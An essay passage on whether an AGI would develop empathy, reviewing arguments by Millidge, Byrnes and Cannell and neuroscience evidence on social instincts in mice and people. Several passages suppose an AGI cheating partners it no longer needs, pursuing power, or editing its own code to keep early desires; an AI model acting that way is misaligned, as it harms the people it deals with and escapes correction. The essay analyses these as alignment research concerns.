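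Efficiency is a good reason to share the machinery that predicts what people will do. It is less clear why the feelings should come along with the predictions. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, offers an explanation:

- An animal has only a few primary rewards, such as food and pain, but its world model can represent countless situations, most of which it has never experienced.
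- To plan, it must guess how good or bad those situations would be. It therefore learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the features of a situation.
- An efficient world model uses the same concept of falling, for instance, whoever is falling. Separate concepts for self and others would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn.
- Another animal's fall will therefore look much like its own to the reward model, which will predict something bad in both cases.

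An animal with entirely selfish drives would thus come to dislike the pain of others by mistake. Millidge thinks this empathy arises because the animal has to guess how rewarding an imagined situation would be. He expects any sufficiently powerful world model to represent other minds, because doing so improves its predictions so much, but he does not think that understanding others is enough to produce empathy. An ideal planner that could look up the exact reward of any imagined situation would understand people perfectly and feel nothing for them. Since an AGI would probably have to guess rewards as the animal does, he thinks it might develop some empathy for people, particularly if it represented their experiences as similar to its own.

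A toy calculation illustrates how the mistake could arise and what would correct it. Suppose an agent predicts how bad a painful event will be for itself with the formula

prediction = a × pain + b × me

Here "pain" is 1 if somebody is in pain, and "me" is 1 if the event is happening to the agent. Otherwise each is 0. The weights a and b start at zero, and the agent learns by adjusting them whenever a prediction is wrong.

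At first the agent experiences only its own pain, which has a value of −1. Both features are present each time, so the learning rule cannot separate their effects and adjusts their values equally. Each ends up at −0.5, which adds up to the correct −1. When the agent then sees somebody else in pain, only the "pain" feature is present, so the prediction is −0.5 and the agent reacts half as negatively as it would to its own pain.

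But the other person's pain doesn't hurt the agent, so the true value is 0 and the prediction was wrong. The correction changes only a, because "me" was absent. As a moves toward 0, b has to become more negative to keep the prediction for the agent's own pain at −1. If the agent keeps experiencing both kinds of event, a ends at 0 and b at −1.

| What the agent has learned from | a | b | Response to own pain | Response to another's pain |
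|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own pain | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Its own pain and other people's | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

This is essentially the objection in Byrnes (2024), *Against empathy-by-default*. Byrnes points out that tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like tofu don't like feta for that reason. A child who loves tofu might have warm feelings about feta, but only until the first bite. Similarly, eating tofu has something in common with watching a friend eat it, but only eating it fills you up. A world model has to track such differences to be useful, and the reward model can then learn to value the two situations differently. Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but he doesn't expect the confusion to last.

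Millidge's point about efficiency doesn't seem to answer Byrnes's objection. Efficiency is a good reason not to keep two complete sets of concepts, but the agent in the example needs only a single concept of pain for everyone, plus a marker for whose pain it is. In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes made the same objection with chocolate as the example, and Millidge agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He sees the effect as a foundation that evolution or AI designers could build on.

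### What would keep the response alive?

Adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach, so if Millidge is right about where empathy starts, something must stop people from unlearning it. The toy agent suggests several possibilities.

One is that the agent is too simple to learn the difference. Suppose it also learns from moments when it is comfortable, so that "me" is 1, "pain" is 0 and the true value is 0. The two weights can't fit all three kinds of event. If the three are equally common, the best compromise is −1/3 for each weight, and the agent will keep responding to other people's pain with −1/3 indefinitely. But it will expect −1/3 when it is comfortable and only −2/3 when it is in pain, so it will be bad at looking after itself. Adding a feature for "my own pain" corrects all these errors and eliminates the empathy. Empathy that depends on such a limitation is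 likely to fade as agents become more capable.

Alternatively, other people's pain may often mean trouble for the agent. If it lowers the agent's reward by 0.3 on average, the weights will settle at −0.3 and −0.7, and the response will persist. A commenter in the online discussion *I expected quite different argument for empathy* suggests that this could happen in very social species, whose young depend on others and so do better when those around them are well. However, such an agent dislikes other people's pain only as a sign of trouble for itself, as it might dislike the smell of smoke. It would learn to ignore their pain once that pain no longer predicted trouble.

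The response could also last because something in the brain protects it. Byrnes's preferred theory is that the brain detects when a thought is about somebody else's feelings and can then withhold the correction. Millidge suggests that some brain region might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a reward or a punishment accordingly, which would produce shared happiness with friends and schadenfreude toward enemies. Byrnes asked how the region would tell friends from enemies, and counts this question among his main research interests. Either mechanism would be a social instinct, so empathy would no longer result from the learning algorithm alone.

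Designers could do something similar on purpose. Millidge suggests choosing the reward model's architecture or training data so that it generalises to human experiences, or directly editing how the AGI represents people. These ideas may be promising, but they rely on designers to build empathy in.

Another version of the argument does not rely on reward models. People are so complicated that the most efficient way to predict them may be to imagine being in their place, using your own mind as the simulator. Imagining their pain would then produce some of the feelings that go with it. One participant in the same discussion objects that people react to what they imagine, and their reactions may be nothing like the other person's feelings. A player who turns a losing game around with a sudden insight can vividly picture the opponent's dismay but will probably grin, and picturing it more accurately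 would not make the player sad.

Another participant accepts that simulating somebody's misery is unpleasant but points out that people can avoid it by not thinking about the person's feelings. They lose little by doing so if the person has no power over them, because they don't need to predict what the person will do. An AGI far more powerful than humans might be in this position. It might also have less reason to use itself as a simulator. A program spread across a data centre has no human body, and its workings could be a poor guide to ours, although training on human writing might make the two more alike.

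Sutskever doesn't think learning explains all of human social feeling. Later in the interview, he says he feels strongly that evolution "baked in" the desire for good standing in society, but that he has no satisfactory idea how. It is easy to imagine genes that connect a smell sensor to a reward, but the brain has no sensor for good standing and has to piece together a lot of information to work out what is going on socially.

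### Are human values those of any good learner?

Cannell thinks he can explain the desire for standing without relying much on evolution. In an online exchange with Byrnes, he argued that human values are mostly what we should expect from any practical learning agent. Hunger and thirst stop mattering once people have eaten and drunk, so they can't explain most of what people learn. In his view, more general motives drive most learning, especially curiosity and "empowerment", a drive to have more control over what happens. People then learn their long-term goals, such as getting rich or saving the world, largely from their culture. An AGI that learned from the record of human experience would pick its goals from the same range.

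Empowerment is defined mathematically as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world, which measures how much the choice of action determines what happens. Suppose a child asks for juice, milk, a story and a song equally often. If the adults ignore every request, the mutual information is zero. If each request reliably brings a different result, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the adults can't tell requests for juice from requests for milk, or requests for a story from requests for a song, it is only 1 bit. A child who learns to influence more people, or to influence them more precisely, gains empowerment. Cannell holds that status is a proxy for this kind of influence, so an agent with an empowerment drive would seek status without a separate instinct for it.

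Byrnes mostly reverses this explanation. He thinks people have an innate drive for status and want power partly because it brings status. He points to similar hierarchies in other species, including a bird called the Arabian babbler. He also doubts that empowerment has to be a separate drive, since an agent with almost any goal can work out that influence would be useful.

Cases that separate status from influence might help to settle this. Somebody who secretly controls a town council has plenty of influence but gets no admiration for it, and many people would find that frustrating. People also blush in front of strangers they will never meet again. If status mattered only for the influence it brings, neither the frustration nor the blushing would make sense. Cannell could reply that people learned these reactions in situations where status did bring influence, and carried them over to situations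 where it doesn't. But people learn quite quickly to ignore other things that stop being useful, so Byrnes's explanation seems to fit these cases better.

Even if Cannell is right about status, empowerment doesn't lead to compassion. The child has the same 2 bits of influence whether the adults obey out of love or out of fear. Cannell doesn't claim otherwise, and he treats altruism separately, as a partly innate system that adds the goals an agent has learned other people have to the agent's own. He thinks it evolved because relatives share genes, and he suspects it would be more fragile than curiosity or empowerment as an AGI became more capable.

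Byrnes and Cannell largely agree about the social instincts. Both think an agent could be competent without altruism or a sense of injustice, and that designers have good reason to want altruism but would have to build it in. Byrnes worries that developers won't know how to do this, or will leave altruism out just to see what happens. Cannell also regrets that some researchers don't seem to care about including it.

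Byrnes and Cannell still disagree about how alien an AGI would be. Byrnes concedes that human goals vary so much that it is harder than it sounds to find one no human would ever have. Some people, for example, try to set records for sitting in ice water. Still, he thinks somebody could in principle build an AGI that wanted to fill the universe with solar cells. Cannell replies that reliably getting a powerful AGI to pursue that goal would be about as hard as getting it to pursue human welfare, and that most failed attempts would produce either a weak agent or one that simply sought power. If he is right, an AGI might well resemble some people we would not want it to resemble.

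### When does cooperation pay?

An agent that wants only power still has to deal with others who have power. Treating them well may be its best policy if they meet repeatedly, both sides gain from cooperating, and each can refuse to deal with a cheat. Some people conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would see this and treat us well.

How far this goes depends on the numbers. Suppose an AGI trades with a company, and each honest deal is worth 3 to it. It can cheat once and get 5, but the company will then refuse to trade, leaving the AGI with its next-best option, which is worth 1 per round. After each round, there is a probability d that there will be another. On average, the total values are

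honesty: 3/(1 − d)  cheating: 5 + d/(1 − d)

Honesty is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. If the AGI could make 50 by cheating once, d would have to be at least about 0.96 for honesty to be as good. This also assumes that the company notices the cheating and can't be fooled again.

The more powerful the AGI is, the better it can do without the company. If its next-best option is worth x per round, honesty is worthwhile only when d, the chance of another deal, is at least 2/(5 − x). When x is 2.5, that chance must be at least 80%. When x is 3 or more, no chance short of certainty is enough, because the AGI does at least as well without the company. People who can neither help nor hurt an AGI are in the same position as the company when x is high. Reciprocity therefore gives the AGI a reason to cooperate with people who are roughly as powerful as it is or have something it needs, but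 not with those who most need its compassion.

Cooperation might turn into caring over time. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett suggests that something like this happens in people. Where laws and social norms work well, most people learn that they don't gain by hurting others. They come to see it as morally wrong, not just unwise, which is why they don't start betraying each other as soon as circumstances change. Another participant adds that being nice brings rewards in almost any environment, so people have little reason to unlearn it.

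Byrnes replies that people usually drop useful habits once they stop being useful. He didn't drive as a child because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. Wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are also generally good ideas, but nobody thinks it wicked not to do them, and people do without a bookmark if a book is too fragile for one. He concludes that people take moral norms to heart because they have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire.

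Barnett clarified that people moralise the behaviour they have learned to see in moral terms, not every useful habit, and suggested that this fits with the innate drive Byrnes describes. The participant who thought that niceness is beneficial almost everywhere also accepted that empathy probably needs some innate help, such as finding smiles rewarding. Both suggestions allow for something built in, so they give little reason to think that a selfish AGI would come to care about people just by trading with them.

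Reciprocity may still explain how humans came to care. On the usual evolutionary account, which Millidge summarises, animals that helped others tended to receive help in return and so left more descendants. Evolution could then have favoured animals that liked helping, because they didn't have to work out each time whether it would benefit them. A person can inherit this liking and act on it towards somebody who will never help them in return. An AGI would have no ancestors to inherit the liking from, and it wouldn't need it if it could calculate when helping would be to its benefit.

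### Raising an AGI in a loving family

Perhaps an AGI could acquire kindness as children seem to, by growing up with kind people. Children who grow up in terrible conditions often suffer, and upbringing affects people's ideas of a good life. If an AGI learns as a child does, it seems natural to expect a loving family to have a similar effect on it.

Byrnes answers that people have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that in these stories the animal often maims someone. A family's love would have no effect on a rock either. How a learner responds to its upbringing depends on its innate traits, and human children have social instincts that make affection and approval matter to them.

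Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI. A machine that became kind if its parents were kind, and resentful if they neglected it, would be following a complicated rule. That rule would need a source, which in people was evolution. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might learn about families from a happy childhood, but it would still want only to make paperclips. He thinks unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness that depends on having kind parents, and that anyone who couldn't program the first certainly couldn't program the second.

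This reply also applies to much of the argument that empathy comes from cooperation and learning. A claim that an AGI will become kind because people cooperate with it, teach it or love it needs an explanation of what in the AGI would turn that treatment into kindness. The fact that the same treatment works on people doesn't show that it would work on an AGI.

But an AI might acquire the rule without anyone deliberately writing it. Nobody writes most of what a neural network learns, and a system trained to imitate people might pick up their habit of returning kindness, along with their habit of bearing grudges. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim about programming, though it doesn't make kindness a product of intelligence. The habit would come from the human examples, and an equally capable system that learned without them could lack it.

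The reply also doesn't count against raising an AGI in a family once it has suitable instincts, which is what Jilk and colleagues proposed. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work, though he isn't sure a family would be necessary. He expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after it leaves home, so its reward function and environment would eventually shape it more than its childhood did. But childhood could still matter a great deal if the AGI took irreversible actions early on, or altered its own code to preserve the desires it had then. He and Jilk's group agree that the first step is to find out how human social instincts work.

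## Evidence from the brain: where social instincts come from

Knowing which parts of the brain produce human social instincts helps us find out how those instincts work. If compassion comes from general learning, a machine that learned the way people do, from similar experience, might develop it too. But if compassion depends on dedicated circuits that people inherit, such a machine could still lack it because nobody had copied those circuits.

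Taking offence at a sarcastic remark must involve the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, because it requires knowledge of language. But the cortex's involvement alone doesn't settle whether the brain also needs an inherited circuit somewhere to make the remark hurt. Steven Byrnes thinks it does, and he has a theory about where that circuit is.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026), Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is no more useful to the animal than random output until it has learned something. A neural network that starts with random settings learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive. The hippocampus, which stores memories, is a natural example in the brain, since a newborn has hardly any memories to recall.

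On this view, genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the mind is not a blank slate. Behaviour that an animal learns from scratch can also be innate in the ordinary sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. The bird's learning system could find the song by trial and error, and every healthy bird of the species would end up singing it.

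A brain circuit can change with experience without learning from scratch. Every time a male mouse wins a fight, a connection in its hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, grows stronger and makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which changes a single number and would not work better if the counter were larger.

He divides the brain as follows:

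| Structures | Share of human brain volume | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex (including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and extended striatum (including the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala) | About 80% | Learning |
| Cerebellum | About 10% | Learning |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem and a few smaller structures | Less than 10% | Steering |

He expects minor exceptions, and he treats the thalamus, which works closely with the cortex, as a mixed case.

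One argument for this division is that the cortex looks broadly similar everywhere, although different areas handle vision, speech, movement and planning. A single learning algorithm could explain this, just as one kind of neural network can learn to produce text, images or robot movements from different data. But areas of the cortex differ in their layers and connections, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

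Another argument concerns the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, which combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each cell's exact connections. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, or less than a sixth of a bit per cell, which isn't enough to encode even one yes-or-no choice for each. If the connections are random at this scale, the cells that receive the mixed signals can use them only by learning which ones are informative.

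The calculation rules out a separate instruction for every cell, but a short rule could still repeat one useful pattern billions of times. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in cells that seem to do a similar job, which is some evidence against such a rule.

According to Asterisk, Fei Chen's team showed in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of mice contain more than their share of the brain's cell types. We would expect this if those regions had many purpose-built circuits while the cortex mostly repeated one design. However, these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and much else, so we can't tell from this variety how many of the circuits are social.

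Byrnes's own main reason for this assumption is that he has spent years using it to explain findings in psychology and neuroscience without hitting a dead end, which is difficult for anyone else to check. He isn't sure whether his view is mainstream, because few neuroscientists ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

### Why it is hard to inherit a reaction to an insult

A genome can build a reflex around a cue it can specify in advance. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is what an incoming bird looks like, and that connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise birds, but which cells do so depends on what the mouse sees during its life. Genes can't specify a connection to those cells because nothing distinguishes them from their neighbours before the mouse has learned. Byrnes thinks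 this is why the brain processes sight twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus, which is part of the brainstem.

Many social situations can't be identified by any simple cue. In *Symbol grounding and human social instincts* (revised March 2025), Byrnes imagines his acquaintance Rita making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To be hurt by it, he has to understand English, know something about politics and work out what people imply. He learned all of this, and his genes contain no description of Rita. Yet he thinks the remark hurts because of an innate drive to feel liked or admired.

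To learn which remarks should hurt, the brain needs a signal that marks the hurtful ones, and it has to compute that signal from something, so learning alone doesn't explain much. Ilya Sutskever raised this puzzle about the desire for good standing. Byrnes calls it a symbol grounding problem, because the brain must connect learned symbols to inherited reactions. An engineer would face the same difficulty if, before training began, they had to write a reward function that referred to whichever part of a neural network would later represent suffering.

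The problem arises only if the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes acknowledges that one could respond by giving up that assumption. Nativists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would give it up, because they think the mind contains many specialised parts that evolved to solve particular problems, such as spotting people who take a benefit without doing what was required in return. If the cortex contained an inherited concept of a cheat, genes could connect it to anger. Some researchers express a similar idea by comparing evolution to pretraining. In their view, a baby's cortex starts with useful settings, which experience then adjusts.

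Cosmides and Tooby support their view with a logic puzzle in which people test whether a rule holds. People find the puzzle much easier when they have to catch somebody breaking a social rule than when the rule concerns letters and numbers. This is suggestive, but adults have had a lifetime of practice with social rules, so the result can't separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. Nativists also need to explain how genes place such an abstract concept in cortical tissue that looks much the same everywhere. Byrnes's theory fits the tissue better, but he has to explain the insult.

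The two views have fairly similar implications for an artificial learner. If the nativists are right, a machine that started with random settings would lack inherited social concepts as well as inherited drives. It might have to learn from data what a cheat is, and it would still need a reason to be angry at one. The views would differ in practice if engineers copied the human cortex in detail. They might copy some social instincts by accident if the nativists are right, whereas on Byrnes's view they would get a powerful learning system with no social instincts.

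### What newborns look at

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a baby does before it has had time to learn must come from the Steering Subsystem. The best-known test checks whether newborns prefer faces. Experimenters slowly move a head-shaped board past a newborn and measure how far the baby turns its eyes and head to follow. Newborns tend to follow a board with a simple drawing of a face further than one with the same features scrambled.

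In 1991, the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this with two mechanisms. An inherited mechanism, mostly outside the cortex, turns the baby towards faces, and a separate system learns from the resulting views what particular people look like. In later experiments, newborns also preferred some patterns that aren't faces but have more features in the top half. This is what we would expect from a crude detector of blobs in roughly the right places.

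Morton and Johnson judged that structures below the cortex mainly controlled what newborns perceive and do. In 2023, Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further, arguing that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think researchers on early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. If they are right, inherited knowledge in the cortex can hardly explain why newborns turn towards faces, though such knowledge could still mature later.

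Studies of young babies are easy to misread. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so a newborn who does it when an adult does may just be interested. Many textbooks describe this as copying, which would require an inherited link between another person's face and the baby's own. Behavior seen at three months may also be learned, because by then a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn. Some learning may even take place in the womb.

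The evidence for the face preference seems to hold up better against these doubts than the evidence for imitation, but it shows only that babies inherit a tendency to look at faces. Byrnes uses goslings to sketch how such a crude detector could lead to an attachment. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes.

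Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the gosling's brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those few hours, the detector trains a learning circuit to recognise whatever is in view, and then the training stops permanently. Genes can't specify what the mother looks like, but they can specify where this circuit sends its output, so its signal can make staying close to her rewarding. Byrnes offers this as a plausible design and says he hasn't read deeply enough to know if goslings work this way. Still, it shows that the insult problem could have a solution, since a crude inherited signal can train a learning system to produce a much better one.

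### Cells that control parenting and the need for company

Experiments on mice provide more direct evidence, because researchers can switch particular cells on and off. Virgin female mice carry stray pups back to the nest, but virgin males often attack them. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* (2021) describes how a male starts to retrieve pups too after he has mated and lived with a female.

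Researchers had long known that the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, was important for parenting. According to *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* (2025), damaging or inhibiting it reduced most maternal behaviour, while electrical stimulation made mothers more responsive. But electrodes and lesions affect many kinds of cell. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard narrowed the search to cells in this area that make a signalling molecule called galanin. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (2024) reports that destroying these cells severely impaired parenting in both sexes. Stimulating them with light in virgin males suppressed attacks on pups.

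The virgin males could not have learned from fatherhood to spare the pups. They already had the cells, and mating and living with a female presumably change how active those cells are. The same brain can therefore support both care and killing, depending on the animal's state. The experiments don't show whether a mouse wants its pups to be well. It might retrieve a crying pup to relieve its own discomfort, much as people scratch an itch.

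More recently, Dulac's group studied the need for company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage and kept each one alone for up to five days. They then reunited the mice for ten minutes and measured how long they interacted. They used females because adult males might have fought or mated instead.

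In all six strains tested, the mice interacted more after isolation. Longer isolation had a stronger effect, up to about five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need. In this way the need resembles hunger, which grows with deprivation and fades after a meal. The isolated mice did not become more anxious or more interested in objects, so they seem to have wanted company and not just stimulation.

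The researchers then recorded from cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the same region of the hypothalamus. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as its companion returned. A separate group became active at the reunion. To find out what the "isolation" cells did, the researchers altered them so that light could switch them on or off:

| What the researchers did | What the mice did |
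|---|---|
| Switched the cells on in mice that already had company (10 mice) | Interacted more |
| Switched the cells on before a reunion (7 to 11 mice per group) | Interacted more afterwards, in proportion to how long the light had been on |
| Switched the cells on whenever a mouse entered one chamber (8 mice) | Avoided that chamber |
| Switched the cells off before a reunion that followed isolation (8 mice) | Interacted less than isolated mice normally do |

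This is strong evidence that a specific group of hypothalamic cells drives mice to seek company. Mice find activity in these cells unpleasant and act to end it. The samples are small, but Liu and colleagues got similar results when they targeted the cells by a genetic marker and when they tested a second strain. Isolation affected some strains much more than others, even though all the mice had grown up in laboratory cages. This suggests that genes help set how strongly mice need company.

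Mice need touch to satisfy their drive for company. Genes can connect signals from touch sensors in the skin directly to a reward, without a learned concept of a friend. But touch may not be the only input. The cells in the hypothalamus responded much more to a reunion with a sister than to a meeting with a strange female. Unless the two meetings involved different amounts of touch, some learned information about who is familiar must also reach the hypothalamus.

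An inherited circuit may work differently at different times of life. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026), an animal's history and genes jointly shape how much contact it seeks. A need for company is also different from compassion. Byrnes cites the isolation experiment, but he expects loneliness, play, love and several other social drives to have their own circuits. The mouse results therefore support his general claim that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but they don't test his explanation of why people care about each other's feelings.

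### How other people's feelings might become rewards

Byrnes sets out that explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It starts from learning circuits he elsewhere calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to use activity in the cortex to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem, such as fear. The first time a child sees a large spider, the brainstem detects something scuttling and triggers a jolt of alarm. A Thought Assessor then learns to predict the alarm from the thoughts that came just before it. Later, the words "there's a spider behind you" can set off the same jolt, even though the brainstem has detected nothing.

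He thinks the brain uses similar circuits to react to other people's feelings. Suppose you notice that your colleague Zoe looks stressed:

1. Her face sets off simple inherited detectors, which signal that you are thinking about another person.
2. That signal briefly draws your attention away from your own body. The part of your world model that usually represents how you feel then settles on whatever feeling fits Zoe, which is stress.
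3. A Thought Assessor that has learned from your own stress responds to this representation. It learns only while you are attending to your own body, so it never gets the chance to learn that Zoe's stress isn't yours.
4. The Steering Subsystem receives two signals at the same moment, one for "another person" and one for "stress". It can react to the combination without any concept of who Zoe is.

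The third step answers the objection in *Against empathy-by-default*. The toy agent in the previous section stopped responding to other people's pain because it corrected its prediction each time their pain didn't hurt it. In Byrnes's scheme, the brain switches off this correction at just those times.

So far the circuit only registers what Zoe seems to feel. To turn this into a motive, Byrnes adds an internal setting that runs from enemy to friend, and he lets the importance of the encounter strengthen or weaken the result. A simplified version of the rule would be

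reward = importance × stance × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose your stance toward someone runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and their feeling runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. If your stance toward a friend is 0.8, their feeling is −0.5, and their importance is 1, your reward is 0.8 × −0.5 × 1 = −0.4. You find their distress unpleasant and have a reason to help. If your stance toward an enemy is −0.8 and they feel equally bad, the reward is +0.4, and you enjoy their distress. If the friend is also your boss, their importance might be 2, which would double the first reward to −0.8.

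In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on the stance and on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

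According to Byrnes, the circuit that produces compassion can also produce a desire for approval, because its inherited detectors respond especially strongly to eye contact, to a face turning towards you and to a voice calling for your attention. At such moments the other person is usually thinking about you. If they look pleased, they are probably pleased with you, and the circuit rewards whatever you did to please them. Somebody whose circuit responded mostly at these moments would crave admiration more than they felt compassion, while the reverse would tend to be true of somebody whose circuit often responded to people across the room.

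This would also explain why Rita's remark hurts. Byrnes has learned what the remark implies about her opinion of him, so his world model represents her as feeling scorn while she looks at him. The Steering Subsystem receives only a signal that somebody in front of him feels displeasure, so it doesn't need any information about politics.

People also care about friends who are far away, and Byrnes thinks Thought Assessors make this possible. The Thought Assessor responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, so the belief stays unpleasant even when you close your eyes. If only a visible spider could trigger a negative reward, you would soon learn to close your eyes to feel better. Similarly, just hearing that an absent friend is ill can trigger Sympathy Reward.

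Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead people to help. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people can get relief by thinking about something else as well as by helping. They can get similar relief by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, isn't fully human or is really doing fine. Byrnes thinks this happens often and that Approval Reward helps prevent it, because people like to imagine that others would admire their compassion.

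Most of this mechanism is hypothetical, and a May 2026 preprint version is still subtitled "a sketch". Byrnes says he is very confident about the inherited detectors and the learning circuits, fairly confident about the trick with attention, and much less confident about the compassion circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the cells that would represent friend and enemy. Byrnes guesses they are in the hypothalamus, in two groups that inhibit each other as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

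Experiments could prove it wrong. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that detect faces or voices, trace their connections, and test whether any cells downstream respond both to the presence of another animal and to the mere thought of one. Showing that such cells also withhold learning would be harder. Behaviour alone would not be enough. For example, rats will free a trapped companion they are friendly with, but Byrnes points out that they might do so because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

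If this account of the mechanism is roughly right, Beren Millidge is correct that general learning supplies the raw material for empathy, but an inherited circuit has to preserve the response and determine whether it is kind or cruel. A designer who built the whole circuit's rewards into an AI would give it spite as well as compassion.

### Could people learn their emotions from their culture?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett questions whether the brain has circuits for particular emotions. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that people construct their emotions from simpler ingredients. On her view, a baby at first feels only pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated, depending on the state of its body. It learns concepts such as anger and guilt from the people around it, largely through words, and its brain uses these concepts to interpret what its body is doing. She points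 out that heart rate, facial expression and brain activity vary so much from one instance of anger to another that no single pattern identifies it.

Byrnes agrees with part of this, since he doesn't expect one inherited circuit for each English word. The mouse experiments don't refute Barrett, because she could accept that hypothalamic cells drive a mouse to seek company and still deny that a mouse with no concept of loneliness is lonely. The mouse paper also puts "loneliness" in quotation marks.

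The main disagreement is about why other people's feelings matter to us. Learning the concept of guilt might turn a vague unpleasant feeling into guilt, but something must make it unpleasant to have hurt somebody. A constructionist can answer that babies depend on others to feed, warm and calm them, so a caregiver's state affects how the baby's own body feels. A child could then learn to care about people without inheriting a brain circuit for compassion.

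This answer gives more hope that a machine could learn social emotions, but the machine would need something like pleasant and unpleasant feelings, a body or another set of needs to regulate, and a long period in which people met those needs. A system that learned emotion words without any of this might describe guilt very well without being able to feel it. Byrnes's earlier question about habits that stop being useful would still apply to a machine with needs. A child who no longer depends on its parents usually still cares about them, and Barrett would have to explain why a machine that no longer depended on people would do the same.

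## Evidence from animals and people: intelligence with different social instincts

Some people have much weaker social instincts than others, whether they inherit those instincts or learn them, and some animals live mostly alone. This variation lets us test whether intelligence needs ordinary social instincts. If it did, people without them should have trouble thinking, and animals that live alone should be bad at solving problems.

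Byrnes relies on evidence from people. He says he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and that they understood language, science and themselves and could carry out elaborate plans. This is a small sample, but psychologists have studied many thousands of people with similar traits.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness. Clinicians rate it with a checklist scored from 0 to 40. A score of 30 is a common threshold for calling somebody a psychopath, though the traits vary by degree across the whole population. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote in 1941 that psychopaths have "good intelligence", and films have since turned this idea into the character of the evil genius.

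Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies with 46,784 participants. The 105 correlations between psychopathy and IQ averaged −.07, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Because IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose psychopathy score is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, has an expected IQ about 2 points below average (2 × 0.07 × 15).

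| Trait | Correlation with IQ | Expected IQ of someone two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −.07 | 98 |
| Charm, grandiosity and manipulation | +.14 | 104 |
| Callousness and shallow emotion | −.16 | 95 |
| Impulsive and antisocial behaviour | −.09 | 97 |

The row for callousness matters most because callousness comes closest to a lack of compassion. Callous people score slightly worse, but if thinking required compassion, the gap would surely be more than 5 points. The correlations also don't show that callousness causes the difference. Prison samples can distort them in either direction, since clever psychopaths may stay out of prison, while some of the other prisoners may be there because of poor judgement.

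Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached almost the same overall figure, −.075, from 152 correlations and 34,253 people, but found no link between intelligence and manipulative charm. When Michels pooled the raw scores from seven of the samples, covering 966 people, the correlation was much stronger, at −.32. The individual samples may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship, or the seven samples may have differed in other ways. Michels gives more weight to the larger analysis. Even if the stronger correlation is right, somebody in the pooled group with a psychopathy score of 33 would have an expected IQ of about 89, and about one in five people with that score would have an IQ above 100.

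IQ tests measure how well people solve puzzles on their own, which is very different from founding a company. Michels adds that there is no convincing evidence that manipulative people get ahead in life. But the psychopathy checklist also counts impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, and either would ruin a business plan even if the person weren't callous. The evidence therefore supports Byrnes's claims about thinking more strongly than his claims about getting things done.

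### How much empathy do these people lack?

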